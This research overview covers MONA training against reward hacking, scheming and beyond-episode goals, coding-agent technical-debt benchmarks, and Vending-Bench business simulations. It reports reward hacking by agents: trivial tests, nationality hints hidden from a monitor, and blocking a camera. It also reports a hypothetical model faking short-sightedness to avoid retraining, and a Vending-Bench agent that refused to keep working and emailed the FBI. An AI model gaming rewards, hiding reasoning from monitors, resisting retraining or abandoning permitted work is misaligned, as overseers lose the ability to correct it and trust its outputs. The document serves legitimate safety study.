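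MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + γ × V(next state),

where the value estimate V comes from rewards observed later in training. MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a language model or a team of researchers, and can spend hours on a forecast but must not wait to see what the action leads to. Training treats every step as a separate episode, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. A high reward at step 10 therefore cannot reinforce what the agent did at step 9 to bring it about.

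The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, because the overseer rewards steps that seem to lead there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's forecasts were perfect, the agent would learn the best policy for the whole task. If each forecast instead gives the value of letting a particular expert take over after the action, the agent will do at least as well as that expert.

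In the earlier example, an action brings a gain of 1 now and a loss 500 steps later. An overseer who foresaw the loss would give the action low approval, and the agent would learn not to take it. If the overseer missed the loss, MONA would train the agent to take the action.

### What MONA prevented in tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

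| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests, and code that passed them without solving the problem | More varied tests and better code |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | Summaries that hinted at the applicant's nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

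The first two tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and lasted only two steps. Both training methods gave the model the same feedback, but they differed in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first step.

In the coding task, the model earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. When asked for a program that sorts a list, the model from ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. MONA produced a lower training reward but better results on hidden tests. The weights help explain the difference, because test quality counted a tenth as much as passing the tests. Under ordinary training, the model could have lost the entire reward for test quality and still earned more overall if its pass rate rose by more than ten percentage points. MONA scored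 the tests separately, so the model could not make up for writing bad tests by passing them more easily.

But trivial tests are still correct, so it is not obvious why MONA should discourage them. Daniel Filan put this to David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, in a podcast interview (*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan 2025). Lindner thought that the language model rating the tests probably gave slightly higher marks to thorough ones, although it was instructed to judge only correctness and validity. The team had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but much of the remaining effect may have come from the rater's slightly higher marks for thorough ones.

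In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing the applicant's income with their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA came close to this. Ordinary training exceeded it, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced this model's performance, but not MONA's.

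The researchers suspect that earlier training had already made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still used hints.

The camera task took place on a four-by-four grid, with up to 50 steps per attempt. Agents trained with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents sometimes needed a horizon longer than one step to complete the task. They still did well without cheating within a range of horizons, but finding that range required knowing how many steps the cheat took. In another test, training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA taught it to stop. MONA therefore changed what the agent learned from its experience,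 apart from any effect on which actions it tried.

### The cost in capability

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer can't recognise its value. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have withheld approval. For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. They proposed it for future systems whose plans people might be unable to evaluate.

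The MONA experiments provide little evidence of how large this loss in performance is. All three tasks had deliberately flawed rewards, so a lower training score often meant better behaviour. To measure the loss fairly, researchers would need tasks with a reliable reward and good strategies that the overseer does not understand.

The main follow-up so far, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), is small. It repackaged the camera task and checked the original team's released results without repeating their full training. In those results, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to the intended behaviour in 99.9% and to no hacking. The MONA agents had received perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already solved the task correctly.

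Heath then replaced the perfect approval with an imperfect version. Two simple classifiers predicted the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between the two was the approval. The best agent never hacked the reward but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might produce a capable and safe agent, or it might bring the cheating back.

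### Foresight or hindsight

MONA and RLHS differ on whether evaluators should see the outcome of an action before judging it. In RLHS, evaluators see what happened, or a simulation of it, because their forecasts are easy to distort. This is not allowed in MONA, and an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports the restriction. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a separate, fixed model, let it make the decision, and used the result as approval. Although training still covered only one step, the agent learned to put hints about nationality into its summaries, and the other model responded to them.

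The two findings are compatible because the outcomes measured different things. The shopping experiment measured whether the customer got a suitable product, which is close to what the customer wanted. In the loan experiment, the outcome rewarded discrimination that the designers had tried to rule out. Hindsight corrects an evaluator's mistaken forecasts, but it also makes the agent better at exploiting a faulty measure of success. The dishwasher case is a mild example of such exploitation, since the measure omitted the cheaper alternative.

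Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts because they expect errors within a single step to be easier to detect and less harmful than schemes that extend over many. A single step gives an agent fewer ways to deceive the overseer and less time to reach situations that nobody understands. This argument is reasonable for deliberate schemes but weaker for slow failures, in which each step looks acceptable. Suppose that each of 1,000 steps does one unit of harm and the overseer notices only harms above five units. The overseer approves every step, and the total harm reaches 1,000 units. Dividing the work into smaller steps can make each one easier to judge, but it also leaves more of the harm too small for the overseer to notice. The overseer could keep a running total instead, but only after identifying which harms to count.

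MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, because sycophancy needs only one step. A chatbot that learns from ratings of single answers already has MONA's short horizon, and GPT-4o's update shows that a chatbot can become sycophantic when the approval itself is a poor measure of quality. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that developers should combine MONA with better methods of judging single actions.

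An overseer who approves actions for their expected long-term results can also be misled about those results. Filan describes an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo about a system that writes a book. A reader approves the opening paragraph after imagining that the finished book will sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Each training step is short-sighted but still rewards progress towards a harmful long-term result. The agent can win approval by making the reader's imagined future look attractive, without tampering with any future reward.

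### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Farquhar and colleagues also prove, using a causal diagram, that MONA's training objective gives an agent no reason to influence later states or rewards. The agent can gain only by influencing the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. But the proof covers only what training rewards, and a trained model may pursue something else. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent might have developed goals that differ from its reward, and might use one action to commit its future selves to pursuing them.

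Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is the unit that designers have in mind, such as one conversation or one game. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training puts pressure on the model to care about consequences. A *beyond-episode goal* concerns what happens after the incentivised episode ends. A short intuitive episode might fail to keep a model short-sighted because the incentivised episode is longer than the designers think, or because the model acquires a beyond-episode goal anyway.

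David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike demonstrated the first possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They gave simple learners a choice in which cooperating lowered the present reward but raised the next one. Suppose cooperating subtracts 1 now and adds 2 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 should never cooperate. But some developers use *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Over ten steps, a learner that always cooperates loses 10 and gains 18, for a total of 8, while one that never cooperates gets 0. Selection therefore favours cooperation, even though each learner's own training ignores the next step. Krueger and colleagues found that this outer process could produce cooperation at γ = 0.

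Some of their learners cooperated even without the outer process. These learners used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. An agent that tends to repeat its actions often receives the benefit of its last cooperation as it cooperates again, and can credit that benefit to the new action instead of the earlier one. Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier choices. That would be hard to do for a chatbot whose users keep returning.

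Companies also select among versions of their models. OpenAI's A/B tests considered usage patterns as well as ratings. If a company repeatedly keeps the versions that people use more over several weeks, it favours model behaviour that brings users back, even if every reward in training came from a single answer. Choosing among a few versions is a much weaker pressure than training, and A/B tests can also be designed to detect slow harm. But the process as a whole then selects for effects over a longer period than a training episode.

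An agent could also develop a beyond-episode goal when the episode boundary is exactly where the designers intended. Training discourages concern for the distant future only when that concern reduces reward now. In the 500-step example, an agent that cared about the later loss would decline the action and miss a reward of 1, so short-horizon training would push it towards accepting. Most choices may involve no such sacrifice. A coding agent that wants working software next year and one that wants approval for today's change might submit the same change throughout training, and so receive the same reward. Language models are also first trained on text by people who plan years ahead, and could acquire long-term aims from it.

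Researchers could look for such goals by repeatedly offering a model a small reward now in exchange for giving up something it might value later. A model that declines the reward probably cares about the later outcome. Accepting it is weaker evidence that the model is short-sighted, because a model that recognised the test might take the reward to avoid retraining and keep its goal. MONA's experiments measured behaviour on the tasks and did not include such a test.

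## Coding agents whose accepted changes make later work harder

Each change to a program becomes the starting point for the next one, so a coding agent can meet today's request in a way that makes next month's harder to meet. Developers usually check the agent's work with a *test suite*, a collection of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Running the suite once, at the time of the change, checks what the program does but not how hard it will be to change later. Two versions with the same output pass or fail the same tests, even if the next feature needs ten new lines in one version and a rewrite of the other.

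*Technical debt* is the extra future work that a quick solution causes. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. A *regression* is a change that breaks something that used to work. Running all the existing tests can reveal a regression immediately, but technical debt appears only when somebody tries to change the program again.

### Three features and a rewrite

Suppose an agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first request is to find a word in Python files, ignoring comments. The agent writes a function that reads a file line by line and skips whatever follows a comment marker. The next two requests are to do the same for JavaScript and C++, so the agent copies the function twice and changes the marker. The code passes all the tests each time.

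The fourth request is to find every call to a given function, even when the call runs over several lines. A line-by-line search cannot do this reliably, so the agent has to replace all three copies with code that analyses the structure of a program. A different agent might have separated the code for reading each language from the code for searching at the start. With invented but plausible numbers, the two approaches compare as follows:

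| Request | Lines written by copying | Lines written with a shared design | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Python | 20 | 60 | Both pass |
| 2. JavaScript | 20 | 10 | Both pass |
| 3. C++ | 20 | 10 | Both pass |
| 4. Calls over several lines | 150 | 40 | Both pass |
| Total | 210 | 120 | |

After three requests, the agent that copied has written 60 lines and the other has written 80, with identical test results. A developer choosing between them would reasonably prefer the agent that copied. If the fourth request never came, this would be the right choice, so taking on technical debt is not always a mistake. But training that scores each request separately would reward the copying all three times, as with the duplicated block in the earlier coding agent example.

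Many coding benchmarks also don't test how an agent's changes affect its later tasks. SWE-bench, one of the best known, gives an agent a reported problem from a real project and the code that human developers wrote. The next task starts from the developers' code again, so the agent never has to build on its own changes. Several newer benchmarks carry the agent's changes forward into later tasks.

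### How code deteriorates in SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called *checkpoints*, with 196 checkpoints in all. One is a code-search tool much like the one above. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of its earlier sessions. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the design, and the tests are hidden from the agent.

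None of the 15 models tested solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints. The scores are low partly because the tests covered many unusual cases that agents had to work out from the specification alone. As the problems progressed, the average pass rate on core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states explicitly, fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Later checkpoints may also be harder in themselves, so this decline doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's earlier code.

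The researchers therefore measured the code directly. *Structural erosion* is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few complicated functions. It relies on *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by roughly one with each decision in the code. Each function has a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

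If a program has one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each, the large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent adds the next feature as extra branches in the large function, bringing it to complexity 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines.

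Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one shared helper function would have been enough.

Orlanski and colleagues then tried two other prompts. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The list of bad habits had these effects:

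| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Bad habits listed | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | Bad habits listed | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT 5.5 | Bad habits listed | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

The code started out much cleaner, but it generally kept deteriorating at about the same rate. Only GPT 5.4, when given the list of bad habits, finished with better code than it started with. One likely reason the deterioration continued is that the prompt changed only how the agent wrote new code. The agent still didn't know what the next request would be, and adding a branch to an existing function was still the shortest way to meet the current one.

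The last column fits poorly with the idea that erosion makes later work harder. GPT 5.5's erosion fell by more than half, yet it passed fewer checkpoints. The prompt may have shifted the agent's effort away from correctness, hiding a benefit from the cleaner code. But if erosion were a major obstacle within eight checkpoints, a reduction this large should have produced a visible gain.

Newer models have barely raised the top score. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's leaderboard, the best result in late 2026 was GPT 6 Astra's 16.3%, or 32 of 196 checkpoints, three more than GPT 5.5 passed. Opus 5.5 had the best pass rate on core tests, 74.0%, compared with 67.3% for the best model in the original paper. Code quality did not consistently improve. GPT 6 Astra's best run had a verbosity of only 0.16, but erosion among the newest models ranged from 0.47 for Fable 5.1 to 0.79 for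 one run of GPT 6 Sol.

### Broken tests in longer projects

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used seven established open-source projects in five programming languages. They divided part of each project's history into *milestones*, groups of changes that serve a common goal, and kept 98 of them. In the isolated version of the benchmark, the agent starts each milestone from the developers' code, while in the continuous version it keeps building on its own code.

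The models, all released by early 2026, scored above 80% on isolated milestones, but the highest score in continuous work was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones in continuous work.

The score combines two measures:

recall = required tests fixed / all required tests

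precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has about 17 tests that the agent must make pass and about 6,200 that must keep passing. If an agent fixes 15 of the 17 but breaks 30 of the others (about half a percent), its recall is 0.88, its precision is 0.35 and its score is 0.50. Its score would be nearly twice as high if it had broken none.

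Over each project, the agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but regressions accumulated faster than the agents fixed them. A single early mistake could make tests fail at many later milestones. The fall from 80% to 38% therefore partly reflects old failures that persisted, and it overstates how much harder new work became. New work probably did suffer too, since a score of 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%, and Opus 4.6 had a recall of only about 56% in continuous work.

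In the middle of a project, agents working continuously typically needed about 17% fewer turns than they did on the same milestones in isolation, because they already knew the code. Later in the project, the effort of dealing with accumulated errors outweighed this saving.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines regressions over still longer stretches of history. Each of its 100 tasks starts at one point in a real project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes ahead. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The score weights round i by γⁱ, where γ is at least 1. When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more, the reverse of ordinary discounting, which favours agents whose early decisions leave the code easy to extend.

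Most of the 20 models in this early-2026 test got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. But the rules forbade either agent to run any tests, so the results show how often agents cause regressions when they cannot test their changes. Agents in ordinary use can run tests, which would have caught many of these regressions before anyone accepted the change. Regressions also showed no clear trend over time. In later rounds they became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and less severe for 11.

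SWE-CI and SlopCodeBench also disagree about what bad code from an agent looks like. Agents write too much code in SlopCodeBench, but in SWE-CI all 20 models changed fewer lines than human developers did for the same result. Chen, Xu and colleagues interpret the extra human lines as an investment in better structure. Each view may be right for its own tasks, but it is hard to infer from the amount of code how difficult future work will be.

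### The same task on two histories

A more direct approach is to give an agent the same task twice, once on code that developers had changed and once on code that the agent had changed. Pan, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), using 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 real Python projects. Before the second task, one copy of the project contained the developers' solution to the first task, and the other contained the agent's. Before the third task, each copy contained two earlier changes. The agent, instructions and hidden tests were the same for both copies, and every task began in a fresh session.

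The researchers first replayed the developers' changes in order and confirmed that they passed all the tests from earlier tasks, except a few that checked behaviour the developers later changed on purpose. So if an earlier test failed on the agent's copy, the agent's work had caused the failure. The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two language models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of results for second and third tasks.

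Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these later tasks on their own code than on the developers' code. All ten combinations of system and model did worse on the agents' code, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. On the first task, where both copies were identical, the difference was 1.8 points the other way, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

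A stricter measure also required all tests from earlier tasks to pass, and on this measure the gap was 14.0 points. The researchers then separated the tasks according to whether the agent's code already failed any earlier tests at the start:

| State of the agent's code at the start | Pairs | Fully solved on developers' code | Fully solved on agent's code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
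| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

The agent's code was as good a starting point as the developers' code, within the study's precision, when it passed all the earlier tests. The entire measurable gap came from code that already failed some of them. Part of that gap follows from how success is defined, because an old failure counts against the new task until somebody fixes it. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from such code.

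This null result matters most for changes that a project would accept. In eight of the ten combinations, agents solved only 41% to 53% of the first tasks, so much of the "failing" code had never worked as requested. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task. A project with good tests would have rejected most of this work. The study therefore gives strong evidence that unfinished work causes trouble later, but no clear evidence that accepted work does.

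The null result has limits too. Pan and colleagues conclude that any disadvantage is no more than half a point, which is correct for the stricter measure. For solving the new task alone, the estimate was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage remains possible. The sequences were also short and the changes small: the typical developer solution changed 17 lines in one file, and the typical project had fewer than 2,000 lines of code. In the search-tool example, the rewrite comes only with the fourth request, so a three-task sequence would have missed it. The 619 pairs also come from sequences that the agents had handled well so far, and debt may be worse where they struggle.

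When agents succeeded on both copies, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenHands was an exception, with 19% more. A human maintainer might find the agent's code harder to follow, but the experiment measured only the effect on the agent that wrote it.

### Two ways to inherit a mistake

In one case that Pan and colleagues describe, Claude Code had to add a function that reads a set of changes from text. It split the text into lines and lost the characters that mark where each line ends, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task asked for a similar feature elsewhere in the program. The agent solved it when working from the developers' code, but when working from its own code, it found its earlier method, reused it and failed in the same way. The fault was present from the first task, and a better test suite would have exposed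 it then.

The other case is closer to a slow failure. The task was to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which had dropped some names the program used. The developers defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the task required. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. Code from later in the project's history relied on the shared definitions, so on the third task the agent's version failed eight of ten tests, with errors unrelated to that task.

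The agent's fix was too narrow, but the benchmark makes the problem look slower to appear than it would be in practice. The developers wrote the later code for a version that had the shared definitions. Anyone adding that code to the agent's version would probably have hit the error immediately and fixed it in a few minutes.

Neither case depends on discounting, and the first could have been found without a longer test. Most of the added difficulty in later work in this study came from faults that were already present when the agent finished its change, but the agent could not see them because the tests were hidden. Running every earlier test after every change would catch these faults. Detecting technical debt in code that passes its tests does require a longer evaluation, and two further tasks were not enough to detect any.

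### Comparing whole project histories

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a plan to compare human and agent work over many releases. It is a *registered report*, in which researchers publish their questions and methods before they collect the results, so they cannot quietly change their measures if they find no difference. The study has no findings yet, so its title goes further than the evidence.

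They will draw on a dataset of 450 mature open-source projects with more than 628,000 recorded issues, such as bug reports and feature requests. For each issue they use, they will restore the code to its state before a developer resolved the issue, then give an agent the issue's description and ask for a solution. They will use only developers' changes from before 2021, to keep AI-written code out of the human side of the comparison. The agents will run on the models GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5.

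The researchers plan to test whether agents change the same parts of the program as the developers did, whether agents' changes add more technical debt, and whether that debt grows faster over successive releases. They will measure debt with automatic code-analysis tools, using 110 measures that include complexity, duplication and how much parts of a program depend on each other. They expect agents to do worse than the developers in all three respects, especially at finding the exact function to change.

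For the third question, the researchers will construct an imaginary history of each project in which the agent's solutions replace the developers'. Suppose a project's actual debt was 100, 110 and 120 units over three releases, growing by 10 per release. If the agent's solutions for each release add 2 units more than the developers' did, the debt in the imaginary history is 102, 114 and 126 units, growing by 12 per release. The researchers will compare these two growth rates across projects.

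The method can cover years of development, but the agent never builds on its own code. Every solution starts from the developers' version, and the differences are added up afterwards. The total therefore doesn't account for early shortcuts that make later ones more likely, or for debt that an agent would have cleaned up. Coppola and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the result a first approximation. The models may also have seen the pre-2021 solutions in their training data, which could make agents look more like the developers than they would on new work.

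SlopCodeBench includes a rough comparison with human projects, whose code can also deteriorate. Orlanski and colleagues measured up to 30 changes from each of 473 Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of these projects and 77% of agent runs. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Popular projects were no less eroded than hobby projects.

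The objection is therefore partly right. Code often deteriorates without agents, so a benchmark that reports only the agents' decline exaggerates what is special about them. The levels in agents' and human code still differ by a factor of two, though the rates of decline are harder to compare. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in agents' code, but an agent's step adds a major feature to a young program, while a human step may be a one-line correction to a mature one. A fair comparison would have people work through the same checkpoints, and SlopCodeBench has no such group.

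### Whether code measures predict later cost

Both SlopCodeBench and the planned study assume that automatic measures of code help predict how later work will go. Pan and colleagues tested this on the 619 pairs in which the agent's code passed its earlier tests. They compared six properties of the agent's earlier change with the developers' version, including its size, its complexity and the number of other parts of the program that depended on it. None of the six predicted when the agent would fail on its own code despite succeeding on the developers'.

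There were only 36 such failures, so the estimates are very uncertain. The effect of complexity could plausibly be anything from very harmful to very helpful. The opposite outcome, success only on the agent's own code, occurred 53 times. It was more likely when the agent's earlier change was simpler than the developers' or had touched functions that the next task needed. Simple code may help later work, even though the study found no sign that complex code hinders it.

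These results weaken the case for using erosion as a warning sign, and so does the fact that cleaner code did not improve GPT 5.5's results. Structure could still matter, because a design can cause no trouble for several requests and then prevent the agent from completing the next one. To detect such a design when the agent finishes, a measurement would have to predict which requests are coming, and counting branches does not help with that.

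Another way to test code is to have someone else use it. Snorkel AI also lists scores for LibraryDesignBench, in which agents design software libraries for other agents to use. The best score in late 2026 was 48.9%, from Opus 5.5. Without a score for human-designed libraries, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the designs and how much from the agents using them.

### Whether stronger models will repair the debt

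Today's shortcuts may not matter much if future models can clean up a neglected program cheaply, and the price of coding work is falling. On the late-2026 SlopCodeBench leaderboard, GPT 6.1 Sol passed as many checkpoints as GPT 5.5 had, at $0.91 per checkpoint instead of $1.51. In SWE-CI, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, with the largest gains among models from 2026.

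Coding agents rarely notice inherited faults on their own while working on something else. In the October study, only 1.9% of tasks that began with failing earlier tests ended with all tests passing. Nobody had asked the agents to repair the old faults, and the tests that would have revealed them were hidden. The same models might have repaired many of these faults if they had seen the failing tests and been told to fix them.

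Stronger models may also create more technical debt, because people will give them larger projects and review less of their work. Agents can complete increasingly long tasks, but one that can finish a week's work without help can also make a week's worth of design decisions before anyone looks at them. To find out whether repair keeps up with this debt, researchers could take programs that older agents had extended many times, have a newer model reorganise half of them, and compare how much work it takes to add the next ten features in each half. Pan and colleagues studied only agents that continued their own work, so their results don't show what happens when a stronger model takes over.

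## Agents that run a business for a simulated or real year

Like a program under development, a business is affected by its earlier decisions, which leave it with stock, debts and a reputation. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents businesses to run, began with a simulated vending machine and moved on to real shops. The best agents no longer collapse partway through the simulated year, as the agents of early 2025 did. But they earn far less than the simulation allows, and some of their profit comes from conduct that could have harmful consequences after scoring stops.

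### The original Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model $500 and an empty vending machine, and charges it $2 a day. The agent can search the web for products and wholesalers, send and read emails, and check its storage and money. A sub-agent acts as the person at the machine, restocking it, collecting the cash and setting prices. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and goods arrive a few days after an order. A formula sets each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, plus random noise.

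Each tool moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next day. A run lasted at most 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save notes and look them up. Its score was

net worth = cash + cash still in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price.

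Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, play for five hours:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day when sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Still selling at the end (day 67) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
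| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than twice as much as the person, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Only three of its five runs ended above $500. Every model, on average, stopped selling before its run ended.

The score also failed to reflect some poor management. In Sonnet's most valuable run, the agent kept ordering new products instead of restocking the machine from its own storage. The growing stock counted toward the score at full cost, whether or not anyone would ever buy it. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not Sonnet's most valuable run.

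### One collapse, step by step

Most of the failures began on the morning of an expected delivery. The agent assumed the goods had arrived because the supplier's confirmation email gave that date, but they might not come until later in the day. It told the sub-agent to restock the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because there was nothing in storage. Waiting a few hours and checking again would have solved the problem.

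In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent looked for someone to blame or to ask for help. It wrongly believed the business would fail after ten days without sales, but the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and soon after it wrote to an executive team that did not exist. At message 245 it announced it was closing the business.

The simulation had no way to close a business, so the $2 daily fee continued. The agent took the charges for theft and, at message 359, emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. When automatically prompted to continue its work, it replied that the business was dead. It kept refusing until the run ended at message 1,076, after about 18 simulated days. By its own count, it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

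This failure happened in a long task, but it was hardly a slow failure in the sense used here, because the first error produced a warning the same morning and the later steps looked absurd as they happened. A few hours' delay became a total loss because the agent could not revise its explanation. Some runs recovered. For example, an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

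Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that agents stopped selling because their memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day when the 30,000-token window filled up and the day when sales stopped was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Nine averages can't rule out a modest effect, and because a full window pushes old messages out, forgetting could do damage long after the window fills. But when the researchers varied the window for GPT-4o mini, agents that could see 60,000 tokens did worse than those that could see 10,000, which is the opposite of what forgetting alone would predict.

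Discounting and episode length don't explain the misread delivery either. An agent trained to optimize only for the next day would still have benefited from having its goods in the machine by the afternoon. Gaps in training are a more plausible cause, and a later result gives this explanation some support. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic, which makes both models, had said that it removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. The two models may also differ in other ways.

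### A full year and a new score

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, deliveries that fail or arrive late, and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's short description of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is now the money balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock no longer counts, so hoarding it lowers the score.

| Model | When reported | Average final balance |
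|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Record before February 2026 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |

The first two figures come from *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a news article. The next two come from the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which averages five runs per model. The last three are six-run averages from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so newer models did not always do better.

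The best agents now evidently keep working through the year. If one of GPT-6 Astra's five runs had collapsed early and ended with nothing, the other four would have had to average about $19,400 to produce the reported average. The standard deviation across the runs would then have been about $8,700 and the standard error of the average about $3,900, both well above the reported margin of $1,074. If 5% of runs collapsed, though, there would still be a 77% chance of seeing no collapse in five runs.

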